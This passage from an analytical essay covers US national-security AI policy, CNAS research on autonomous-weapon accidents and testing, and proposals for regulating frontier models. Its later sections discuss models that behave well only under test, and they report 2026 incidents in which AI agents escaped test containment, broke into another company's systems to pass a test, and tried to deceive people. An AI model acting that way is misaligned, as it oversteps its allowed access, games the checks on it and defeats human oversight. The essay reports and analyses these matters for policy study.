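Of the 44 staff on the commission's final list, which excludes interns and outside contributors, 17 are also listed as staff in SCSP's September 2023 report. They include all five of the commission's executive staff, among them its general counsel and its head of communications. The report also lists two former interns. SCSP therefore kept the people who knew which congressional aides to call and how to draft a bill, although it lacked the commission's mandate from Congress.

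Others continued the work elsewhere, including Matheny, who joined the White House the month the commission published its final report. Christopher McGuire, a research analyst, is apparently the Chris McGuire who was writing about China's AI industry with Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026. The commission's ties to companies came mostly through its members, several of whom kept their industry jobs while they served.

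### SCSP on generative AI

In 2023 SCSP formed a task force on generative AI, chaired by Andrew Moore, the former commissioner, and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. It brought in researchers and some of the main companies building frontier models. SCSP staff turned the results into memos for senior officials on the economy, governance, diplomacy, defence and intelligence. The staff disclosed that they had used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to summarise research, suggest text and look for counterarguments, and that people had checked the output.

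In a clear change from 2021, SCSP treated language models as possibly the most significant of recent technological advances and as a potential step towards artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. It counted China among the very few countries able to build the largest models, though behind the United States. It wanted the United States to lead in AI and write the rules for it with allies, but also to avoid a "destabilizing AI arms race". These aims can conflict, because a rival may respond to an American lead by building faster. SCSP's answer was dialogue, shared norms and enforceable rules on AI weapons, though in its summary it wrote more about winning the competition than about calming it.

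SCSP referred to the extinction statement that Dan Hendrycks had organised in May 2023, and reasoned that if AI did pose risks on the scale of pandemics or nuclear war, the country should recover the sense of purpose behind the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings. It believed that falling behind would be the greater mistake, and warned against being "paralyzed by a desire to eliminate every risk". Hendrycks drew a different lesson from the same danger. At Brookings that September, he argued for common rules that would make it possible for companies to slow down.

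It therefore recommended that the White House regularly gather leading AI experts to teach senior officials, as the Senate was about to do in its own AI forums, and that the national laboratories share their supercomputers with start-ups. It also proposed "MedShield", a round-the-clock centre in the Defense Department that would detect biological threats and coordinate the response, partly because generative AI might make such threats worse. The centre would directly address a catastrophic danger, but by strengthening the country's defences rather than restricting the models.

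Another proposal, "AlphaStrategy", would combine predictive models from across government to advise on national-security decisions. As evidence that this could work, SCSP cited a commercial system that had reportedly predicted the start of Russia's war in Ukraine almost to the day. One correct forecast proves little without a record of the system's other forecasts, including any false alarms. Under the commission's standard of justified confidence, a president would have needed that record before relying on such a system.

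SCSP was more cautious about foreign policy. It asked the State Department to lead work on several layers of international institutions and dialogues to reduce "high-consequence risks". In its governance memo, it said rules were urgently needed because AI was developing quickly and governments were moving slowly. Its leading example of an immediate threat was disinformation.

The organisation has since widened its scope again. SCSP's *What We Do* calls 2025 to 2030 the "critical window" for competition with China and Russia. SCSP now publishes scorecards comparing the United States and China technology by technology, and has scheduled a conference in Washington for November 2026. In March 2026 it named the members of a task force on AI and the future of work, which it runs with the chipmaker Nvidia. Senator Mark Warner said the group would concentrate on retraining and educating workers,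 according to SCSP (2026).

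## Military AI safety and stability research at CNAS before 2023

CNAS researchers wrote about how military AI could fail long before senators asked about the dangers of chatbots. In 2015 Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz published their first primers on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Over the next six years, they and Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, worked out how such systems might cause accidents and how an accident could start or prolong a war.

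### Why testing cannot remove accidents

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) examined how much harm an autonomous weapon could do when it failed, assuming it behaved lawfully under most conditions. He set aside the legal and moral questions that were the focus of most of the debate on these weapons.

The damage a faulty autonomous weapon can do depends largely on how long it can keep failing before someone stops it. Scharre compared two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew must fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours and dives into any radar it finds. If both had the same sensor and the same fault, the Harpy would have far more chances to hit something friendly or civilian. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it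 ran out of ammunition. Identical drones would also share the fault, so a whole fleet might fail in the same way at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same error.

Testing catches many faults, but Scharre gave reasons to expect it to miss some. Rigorous testing can reduce programming errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Other failures come from the software's interactions with its surroundings, and there are too many of these to test individually. On their first Pacific deployment, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line, because of a fault that testing had not revealed.

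Scharre drew on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to explain such failures. A system is prone to these accidents if it is both complex, so that its parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open valve.

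Scharre's main military example was the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot's computer misclassified a British Tornado as a missile. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft failed, as it had in many exercises, and the operator approved the shot. Army researchers blamed automation bias, meaning uncritical trust in a machine's output. On 2 April another battery reported a missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its operator brought the system to "ready", apparently unaware or forgetting that in automatic mode it would then fire by itself, and the missile it fired hit a US Navy fighter.

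Those were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, but batteries could have observed friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. Scharre used similar arithmetic to warn against trusting reassuring test results. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter seems safe, but over a million encounters it would make about 100 such attacks.

Scharre concluded that failures of autonomous weapons are inevitable over a long enough period. The same is true of almost any machine, so the rate of failure matters more in deciding whether to use one, and some organisations have kept that rate very low. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under it. Scharre discussed this record but thought it effectively impossible to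 impose the same discipline on autonomous weapons across many armed forces and countries.

Scholars still disagree about how far good organisation can prevent accidents in complex systems. *Machine Failing* (2024) adds that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software may also cause accidents. If such flaws cause many accidents, better purchasing could prevent some that would be unavoidable under Perrow's theory.

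Scharre proposed keeping a person to approve each target wherever communications allowed, because that person could prevent further mistakes even if they failed to prevent the first.

### Danzig's doubts about human control

Danzig had less faith in this safeguard. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he judged keeping "humans in the loop" to be "of little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) explains that officers now learn about a battle mostly from screens. If computers supply all the information an officer uses to judge a recommended attack, the officer is no longer an independent check. In one of the article's scenarios, an AI system blames Russia for a North Korean cyberattack, so the human who decides whether to retaliate is considering the wrong country.

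The Patriot shootings support both Danzig and Scharre, and suggest that a human supervisor is better at ending a run of mistakes than at catching the first one. The operator who approved the shot at the Tornado added nothing to the computer's judgement, as Danzig would have predicted. The Army put its Patriot batteries on standby after the first shooting. This did not prevent the second, but Scharre argued that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft.

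Danzig discussed AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems together. He argued that military superiority is not the same as security, because a stronger arsenal may deter attacks but cannot prevent accidents. He added that other countries tend to copy new technology soon after it is invented, often with lower safety standards, so American innovation can lead to more accidents that harm Americans. Danzig thought that nobody could reliably estimate these risks, and he saw no apparent way to stop them from growing.

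He also pointed out that an army cannot test its systems as fully as a company can test self-driving cars on public roads, because it will meet some of its enemy's tactics for the first time in battle. He therefore wanted designers to plan for failure, for instance with built-in off switches and outside teams that look for weaknesses. He wanted Washington to help its rivals avoid accidents too. His report reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny, later CSET's founding director, used when he ran IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. One question on it was whether the United States would regret having developed a technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it.

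### How an accident could become a war

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre examined how military AI could affect relations between states. They began with the limits of machine learning. Machine learning systems can be brittle, meaning that they work well in conditions like those they were trained in but may fail badly when conditions change. A self-driving car, for example, may be safer than a human driver in some settings but cause a death in a situation that a person would have handled easily.

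Horowitz and Scharre expected brittleness to be especially dangerous in a crisis, when the forces of rival states operate close together. A ship's captain will understand an order to defend a government's territorial claims without starting a war, but they wrote that even the most advanced AI systems of the time could not follow such broad guidance. Language models have since made that claim look dated, though their ability to interpret an order doesn't prove that they would show sound judgement in an unfamiliar crisis.

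Scarce data makes the problem worse. Machine learning usually requires a great many examples, and some of the events that matter most to armed forces have hardly ever happened. A warning system, for example, has no large set of nuclear attack records to learn from. Developers can simulate attacks, but the system then learns what they imagine an attack would look like.

False alarms, by contrast, have happened, and Scharre had earlier described one from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected from clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. An officer with automation bias might have passed on the alarm. Because of this risk, Horowitz and Scharre recommended caution about using AI in early warning, even where it only advises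 a human.

Speed creates a different danger, even if every system works correctly. If one side's machines react at once while the other side's wait for human approval, the slower side may lose, so each has a reason to remove the human even if it would rather not. A minor clash could then escalate through several exchanges of fire before any leader had time to intervene. In 2016, Scharre compared this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. Researchers dispute the cause, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading after a sudden drop, but nobody has the power to halt a war in that way.

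Leaders may also be unable to recall autonomous weapons. Armed forces want drones that continue their missions after losing contact with their operators, but those operators could not then order them to stop. Drones already in the field might keep attacking after a ceasefire and wreck the truce. The same problem has arisen with human troops, as when British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans because they had not heard that their governments had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812. With autonomous weapons, a government might also not know whether any human on the other side had intended the attack.

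Horowitz and Scharre noted that AI could also make war less likely, since better intelligence analysis might help governments judge one another's strength and avoid wars that begin with a miscalculation.

### The race to the bottom on safety

Horowitz and Scharre also considered talk of an AI "arms race" overblown. AI is a general-purpose technology, like the internal combustion engine, and armed forces were spending relatively little on it. To them, military adoption of AI looked like a continuation of the adoption of computers. They worried instead about a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each state cuts testing for fear that others will field their systems first. This could happen even between two states that spend very little on AI, since they could still skip most of the tests.

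Horowitz and Scharre explained the logic in words, but a simple game with illustrative numbers shows when it holds. Two states each choose between testing a new system fully and cutting tests to field it sooner. If both test fully, each gets 0. A state that cuts tests has accidents that lower its own payoff by 2 and its rival's by 1, for instance by causing an unintended clash. If only one state cuts tests, it fields its system first and the other loses 3 by falling behind. Being first is worth 3 to a state that badly wants superiority, or 1 to a state that mainly wants to avoid inferiority.

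| One state's choice | Its rival's choice | Its payoff if being first is worth 3 | Its payoff if being first is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing | Full testing | 0 | 0 |
| Cut tests | Full testing | 1 | −1 |
| Full testing | Cut tests | −4 | −4 |
| Cut tests | Cut tests | −3 | −3 |

When being first is worth 3, a state does better by cutting tests whatever its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival tests, and −3 instead of −4 if the rival cuts tests too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states cut tests and get −3, although both would be better off with full testing.

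When being first is worth only 1, a state should cut tests only if its rival does, because cutting them while the rival tests fully would bring −1 instead of 0. This is an assurance game, like the exchange of pledges on nuclear launch that NSCAI proposed, so each state's choice depends on what it believes its rival is doing. With these numbers, a state will cut tests if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be cutting them.

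More generally, the result depends on how the harm a state suffers from its own accidents compares with the gain from being first and the loss from being second. If that harm is smaller than both, the state will always cut tests. If it is larger than the gain but smaller than the loss, the state will cut tests only when it expects its rival to. If it is larger than both, the state will always test. The harm that its accidents do to the rival doesn't affect a self-interested state's choice, though it makes the outcome worse for both when neither tests.

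The assurance game is closer to what Horowitz and Scharre described, since they wrote of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" driven by fear of what others will do. Public commitments to testing, one of the remedies they discussed, could reduce that fear.

War can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma by raising the value of being first. Horowitz and Scharre thought the pressure to hurry was greatest just before and during wars. One of their examples was Germany in the Second World War, which diverted money from proven technologies to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. But this example also exposes a weakness in the argument, because a state may gain little by being first to field a weapon that does not work.

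Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that armed forces have strong reasons to want equipment that works, and that existing safety procedures might work for AI with some adaptation. Their examples of competition leading to haste came from self-driving cars, airliner autopilots and the world wars. These examples are suggestive but do not show that any armed force had cut its testing of AI because a rival was doing the same.

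### The Pentagon's rules

The Pentagon had rules on autonomous weapons before CNAS began its research. Directive 3000.09, dated 21 November 2012, was meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of "unintended engagements", attacks on people or objects that the operators had not meant to target. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the directive, adopted the term in his 2016 report for CNAS and explained how such attacks could happen. The idea later made its way back to the Pentagon. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023) analysed the revised directive for CNAS.

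The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He explained that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, so the release of ChatGPT two months earlier does not explain the timing. He also said that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) identified the main addition as a working group to support reviews by senior officials. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, agreed that the new text clarified the policy more than it changed it, though she had once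 been Horowitz's research assistant.

Critics of autonomous weapons were less satisfied. The Arms Control Association thought the Pentagon had clarified the review process to make it easier to put such weapons into service. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers. It cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked whether any had gone through it since, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the review had ever stopped a dangerous weapon or whether the department had never needed it.

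The Defense Innovation Board proposed five AI principles in 2019, and the Pentagon adopted them in early 2020. They cover far more than weapons and require the department's AI systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two bear most directly on the CNAS research, since a brittle system is unreliable and a system that nobody can recall is hard to govern. Horowitz and Scharre found the principles useful because officials who want more safety work can cite them when arguing with colleagues. But they warned that a statement of principles does not create the procedures needed to enforce it.

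The Pentagon has since moved towards greater autonomy. In April 2026 it approved a targeting doctrine stating that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, but cites as a possible justification the same competitive pressure that Horowitz and Scharre had described as a danger. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon was also working to deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command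 by December.

### The project of August 2022

On 17 August 2022, fifteen weeks before the release of ChatGPT, CNAS (2022) announced a multi-year project on AI safety and stability. Its three lines of work were preventing and limiting catastrophic AI failures, improving the Defense Department's processes for ensuring that AI is safe and secure, and compute governance. Five CNAS research programmes were to take part, including those on defence and on Asia.

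The work on Pentagon processes continued what Scharre had been doing since 2012. He and Danzig had also written about catastrophic failure. Scharre's 2016 report warned that a fleet of faulty weapons could kill large numbers of friendly troops or civilians, and Danzig had covered loss of control over AI and synthetic biology. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* lists a 2018 grant for Danzig's work under global catastrophic risks. CNAS had also chosen compute governance as a subject before ChatGPT, though it was less connected to the earlier research, which was about how armed forces used AI rather than who could obtain the computing power to build it.

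The announcement was nevertheless about AI in "national security applications". It mentioned military competition and the brittleness of current systems, but not chatbots or the companies building general-purpose models. Scharre had mentioned artificial general intelligence in 2016, but only in a footnote, where he wrote that such systems might pose more serious challenges and referred readers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Most of the catastrophes he and Horowitz had studied began with an armed force using a machine it did not fully understand. In May 2023 he was discussing whether a company should need a licence to train a model. He had by then been concerned about catastrophic failure for several years, but government control over civilian developers was a substantial addition to that concern.

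## How the Pentagon's idea of reliable AI was applied to frontier models

Engineers call a system reliable if it performs a stated task, under stated conditions, with a failure rate its users can accept. Pentagon testers could usually specify all three. When CNAS researchers turned to models such as GPT-4 in 2023, they had to work out which parts of military testing would still be useful for systems that answer almost any request from almost anyone.

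### How many tests are enough

Suppose the Pentagon will accept a weapon only if it attacks the wrong target in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. A weapon that fails exactly that often passes one trial with probability 0.9999, and n trials in a row with probability 0.9999ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower, testers need a run of successes so long that such a weapon would complete it less than 5 percent of the time:

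0.9999ⁿ < 0.05, which requires n > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

They therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if the test plan allows one failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the tolerable failure rate, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000.

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the encounters the weapon will have in use. Thirty thousand trials over open desert are weak evidence of how it will behave in a harbour full of fishing boats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* warns that military AI may perform worse under attack or when it meets data unlike its training data, the brittleness Horowitz and Scharre had described. Nobody will fire 30,000 missiles to test one design, so testers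 must run most trials in simulation, and their confidence depends on how realistic the simulation is.

### What changes with a general-purpose model

A chatbot's developer could draw a random sample of 30,000 user requests and count the harmful answers. This would test reliability, but only for ordinary use during the sampling period. Even with a good result, such as a rate of 1 in 10,000, a chatbot that receives 10 million requests a day would give 1,000 harmful answers a day. The public can live with wrong restaurant addresses, but a single usable recipe for a nerve agent could be a catastrophe.

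Someone who wants that recipe tries one wording after another until one works, and can then share it. The failure rate for ordinary users is almost irrelevant to how easily he will succeed. Users also discover abilities that the developer did not know about, and testers cannot count failures at a task that nobody knows the model can do.

A model that acts against its developer's intentions is even harder to test. If it can tell a test from real use, it may behave well only in the test. The trials would then not be a sample of how it behaves in real use, so a million successes would be no more reassuring than 30,000.

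Some of the Pentagon's other practices do not depend on a fixed task. Independent testers are valuable for any product whose maker wants it to pass. Red teams attack a system to find its worst failures, not to measure its average performance, so they suit the problem of deliberate misuse. Releasing a model to a small group first limits the damage while users discover what it can do, and incident reports let developers learn from each other's failures. However, none of these practices produces a failure rate, and a red team that finds nothing may have missed weaknesses that other testers would have found, or that it would have found itself with more time.

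### CNAS's advice to the White House

Two commentaries that CNAS promoted in June 2023 had already discussed regulating civilian models. The Hill's *The Time to Regulate AI Is Now* (2023) welcomed the agreement between the parties and the companies at the May Senate hearing, and rejected the idea that light regulation would keep a few firms from dominating the most advanced AI. Just Security's *Weighing the Risks* (2023) divided AI's risks by who was best placed to deal with them. It argued that governments already had tools for old problems that AI made worse, such as bias and invasions of privacy. They would have to work with civil society on new problems, such as mass unemployment, as these became clear. Private research would do most to prevent a loss of control over powerful systems, while government provided funding and controls on models.

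In May, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on national AI priorities. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) replied on 20 July with *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, which gave government a much larger role. They wrote in a personal capacity, since CNAS takes no institutional positions. They expected managing the risks of frontier AI to resemble cybersecurity, where defenders assume that their systems have hidden weaknesses and that someone will look for them.

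They wanted developers to assess risks before training began, and ideally to need a licence for any training run above a set amount of compute. A regulator can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, but not one based on the model's abilities. They suggested about 10²⁷ "bit operations", a unit from the export rules that counts a 16-bit calculation as 16 operations. For 16-bit calculations, that is roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat below the 10²⁶ that Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example. A training run of that size would cost around $100 million, so the rule would cover only a handful of developers.

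Fist and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms would weaken a fixed threshold, which is a reason to lower it over time. But they suggested raising it slowly as safeguards improved, to spare smaller companies. They did not settle how a regulator should balance these considerations, though they wanted technical experts to help set the threshold and tests of each model to supplement it.

Most of Fist and colleagues' advice on testing concerned the period between training and release. They wanted testers to try to bring out hidden abilities with carefully worded requests and with fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Testers would also examine the model both alone and connected to other software, and study how it reached its answers as well as the answers themselves. Fist and colleagues also worried that unsafe models could pass, for example if a developer had trained them on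 the test questions, deliberately or by accident. They recommended putting a unique string of text in test documents so that developers could find these documents and remove them from training data. They also wanted tests to withstand deliberate deception by the model.

Outside evaluators would check the developer's work. They would need extensive access to the model, professional accreditation, and pay that did not depend on the result. Cybersecurity officials and the National Security Agency could explain which hacking abilities would be dangerous in a public model. The developer would then have to justify the release in a written assessment that took into account what people could already do with existing models.

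Fist and colleagues preferred that companies offer models through a website or another controlled connection, starting with a small group of trusted users. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can monitor for misuse and withdraw access, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Fist and colleagues thought a company should repeat its assessment after release if it trained the model much further or if users discovered new abilities, much as the Food and Drug Administration continues to monitor medicines on the market. Each company would also need internal auditors and strong protection against theft. Some details would go only to regulators and outside evaluators, because full public disclosure could help foreign competitors or make tests easier to cheat.

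Their proposals for data centres went furthest beyond the Pentagon's experience. The government would track every centre able to train a frontier model efficiently. These centres would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and check the identity of customers who used large amounts of compute. A January 2021 executive order had already called for identity checks on foreign users of American cloud services, to stop hackers. Fist and colleagues proposed a narrower version that would affect far less than 1 percent of cloud customers. The threshold could be the total FLOP used in training for a trained model, or the combined speed in FLOP per second for rented chips, which a provider knows before the customer starts work.

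GovAI's *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the same White House request, also proposed checking customers who buy very large amounts of compute and requiring reports of large training runs. In October, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) set out a scheme modelled on banks' identity checks, partly to close loopholes in export controls. Fist had written *Frontier AI Regulation* with Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and the CNAS reply cited that paper. CNAS therefore seems to have drawn more on civilian research into AI governance than on weapons testing for its ideas about compute.

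To enforce all this, Fist and colleagues asked Congress to create a regulator that could license the release of frontier models. They also asked it to consider new liability rules, such as making developers pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. In the meantime, they proposed that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that met minimum standards. This last proposal is the closest to the JAIC's position, since it relies on the government's power as a customer, but it would do little about a company that could afford to lose government business.

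### *Catalyzing Crisis*

In the spring and summer of 2023, many people used "catastrophic" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers tried to distinguish them in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) by classifying crises according to how well governments can respond. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, is at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and causes large losses of life or wealth. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. An engineered epidemic that filled the country's hospitals for months would be a catastrophe if the government eventually contained it. Under this definition, better preparation can turn a potential catastrophe into a lesser disaster, which fits Drexel and Withers's recommendation to strengthen American resilience.

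They sorted the sources of catastrophic risk into four groups: new abilities, technical failures, the use of AI inside complex systems, and the conditions in which companies and states develop AI. The third group includes automation bias and tight coupling, both central to Scharre's 2016 report on autonomous weapons. The fourth includes competitive pressure, the subject of his work with Horowitz on the race to the bottom. The first group is the most important for extending the framework to chatbots, because it covers abilities that emerge unexpectedly or stay hidden until someone looks for them.

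Drexel and Withers wanted the government to study the use of AI in areas such as finance, biosecurity and nuclear command, and to improve tests of general-purpose models. They conceded that the deep-learning systems of 2024 did not yet obviously change the risk of catastrophe much in any one area, but argued for acting while the government still had time to shape how people used the technology. They also thought AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China, because of its haste to develop AI, its poor handling of past crises and its censorship of accidents. These are plausible reasons to worry about China, but weak grounds for comparing it with the United States, where the leading companies were building more capable models.

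### Objections from engineers and from inside CNAS

Safety engineers such as Heidy Khlaaf object that "safety" loses its meaning without a defined use. An engineer can certify a brake for a car of a certain weight at certain speeds, but not for every vehicle. Likewise, passing a list of tests does not show that a chatbot is safe to guide a missile or advise a patient.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) applies a related argument to foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. It notes that American nuclear researchers devised the first risk-analysis frameworks during the Cold War, and argues that a foundation model in a defence system must meet established risk thresholds like any other component. It adds that weaker evaluations would themselves start a race to the bottom. In *Safety and War*, the AI Now Institute, a research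 group critical of the AI industry, also questions the independence of evaluations, complaining that only the suppliers of some military AI know how it performed in them.

The engineers are right about a model inside a weapon, because its use is known and testers can specify the task and conditions and hold the complete system to a failure rate. CNAS's advice on civilian models was mainly about whether a model could give a malicious user a dangerous ability. Without knowing what every customer will use a model for, testers can check whether it helps a novice make a particular toxin. But such a test can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that the model is safe. Fist and colleagues admitted that no method could reliably predict a planned model's dangerous abilities, so a developer whose model passes can claim only that testers have not found such an ability so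 far.

*To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller*, a September 2023 commentary in The Messenger that CNAS lists among its own project's work, made a different complaint. It argued that the focus on frontier models was diverting attention from specialised tools that were already dangerous. Its example was MegaSyn, the drug-discovery program whose toxic molecules Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned when they excluded narrow systems from their definition. Later tools of this kind could stay well below any compute threshold designed for GPT-4's successors.

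Fist and colleagues had cited the same program as evidence of the risks of AI in chemistry, so the example exposes a gap in their proposals. Their partial answer was that existing controls on dangerous research and arms exports already covered some specialised tools, while general-purpose models with similar abilities could fall outside them. But arms-export rules do little about a program that someone runs at home. MegaSyn's output, however, was a list of molecules that software predicted to be deadly, and a would-be poisoner would still have to make one. A chatbot that could guide him through making it would add a danger that MegaSyn does not pose.

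Another reply, published in Just Security in June, was that society can work on several AI problems at once because different people are responsible for each. That is true of a chemist and a bank regulator, but less true of the few congressional aides who understand AI, because the same aides have to cover several of the problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) made a similar point about researchers with limited resources, and argued that more urgent harms should come first. It also cited signs that AI progress had slowed, but that reason for delaying work on existential risks has since become much weaker.

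### From "safety" to "security"

The CNAS project was still called AI Safety and Stability when it held a panel on *Catalyzing Crisis* in July 2024, according to CNAS's *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security*. Its current name is the title of CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, which gives no reason for the change. In engineering, safety usually concerns accidents and security concerns deliberate attacks, but the renamed project still covers the risk of losing control of AI. Its published aims include misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The project has also kept its work on Pentagon testing and compute, and added Chinese decision-making and economic policy.

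The new name may have appealed more to officials who associated "safety" with delay. That would fit the language of later work such as *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), whose subtitle presents risk management as a way to "drive American leadership". The NSCAI had similarly argued in 2021 that better testing would speed up adoption.

Events in 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell accidents from attacks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find a way to pass the test. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) emphasises that no human directed the intrusion. Hugging Face had no way to distinguish OpenAI's accident from any other attack by how it looked. CNAS's *AI Policy Lab* reports that Anthropic, Google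 DeepMind and Meta also disclosed that summer that agents (models that can carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026) reports that agents tried to deceive real people during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute.

Brittleness describes these cases poorly, since the models found their way through unfamiliar networks. The task and the conditions were also clear, yet a tester who counted only correct answers could have recorded a success. Danzig's recommendations to design for failure and to use off switches and outside teams hold up better. Fist and colleagues' brief 2023 recommendation that evaluations should not themselves create unacceptable risks also holds up better.

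In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the people who ran the test, calling it negligent and comparing it to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. His criticism is compatible with CNAS's concern about misalignment. Better containment might have prevented the intrusion, but a system that looks for ways out needs much stronger containment than a program that predicts helicopter repairs.

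One of the OpenAI models had not been released, so an assessment shortly before release would have come too late. Fist and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem in 2023, when they wanted safeguards well before release and preferred licences to cover development. In its 2026 article, CNAS asks for government oversight of models that companies use only internally, and for mandatory reports of incidents involving them. OpenAI apparently learned of the intrusion about a week after it happened, when Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. A duty to report incidents would not have helped during that week, so CNAS also wants companies to tell the government how they monitor their own models.

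## Confidence-building measures and the 2023 Political Declaration

Horowitz and Scharre expected some military AI systems to fail however carefully armed forces tested them, so they also looked for ways to keep a failure from starting a war. They drew on confidence-building measures (CBMs), a Cold War tool for making unintended conflict less likely without banning any weapon. Examples include notifications, public statements and hotlines.

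### How the Cold War measures worked

In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. Both governments accepted that war was possible, but neither wanted one to begin by mistake. If an American bomber strayed into Soviet airspace during a crisis, Soviet leaders with no quick way to ask about it would have to guess whether an attack had begun. A message from the president could not prove that the crew was lost, but it would give Soviet leaders a reason to wait and check his explanation against the bomber's next move.

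The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 applied the same thinking to navies. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set up ways to announce naval movements, and provided for regular meetings. This helped captains tell ordinary rivalry from unusual behaviour and let them leave complaints for the next meeting. Horowitz (2026) judges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

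Arms control is more demanding than confidence-building measures (CBMs) because states agree not to build, field or use a weapon. The hotline and the naval agreement did not remove any missiles. A state therefore loses little if its rival breaks a CBM, and has less need to inspect the rival's arsenal. The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR 2023) favoured CBMs for military AI partly because it considered a blanket ban unrealistic.

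Later CBMs have had mixed results. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes on their border in 2020, though soldiers on both sides generally followed a rule against using firearms, which probably saved lives. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued.

### The proposals of 2020 and 2021

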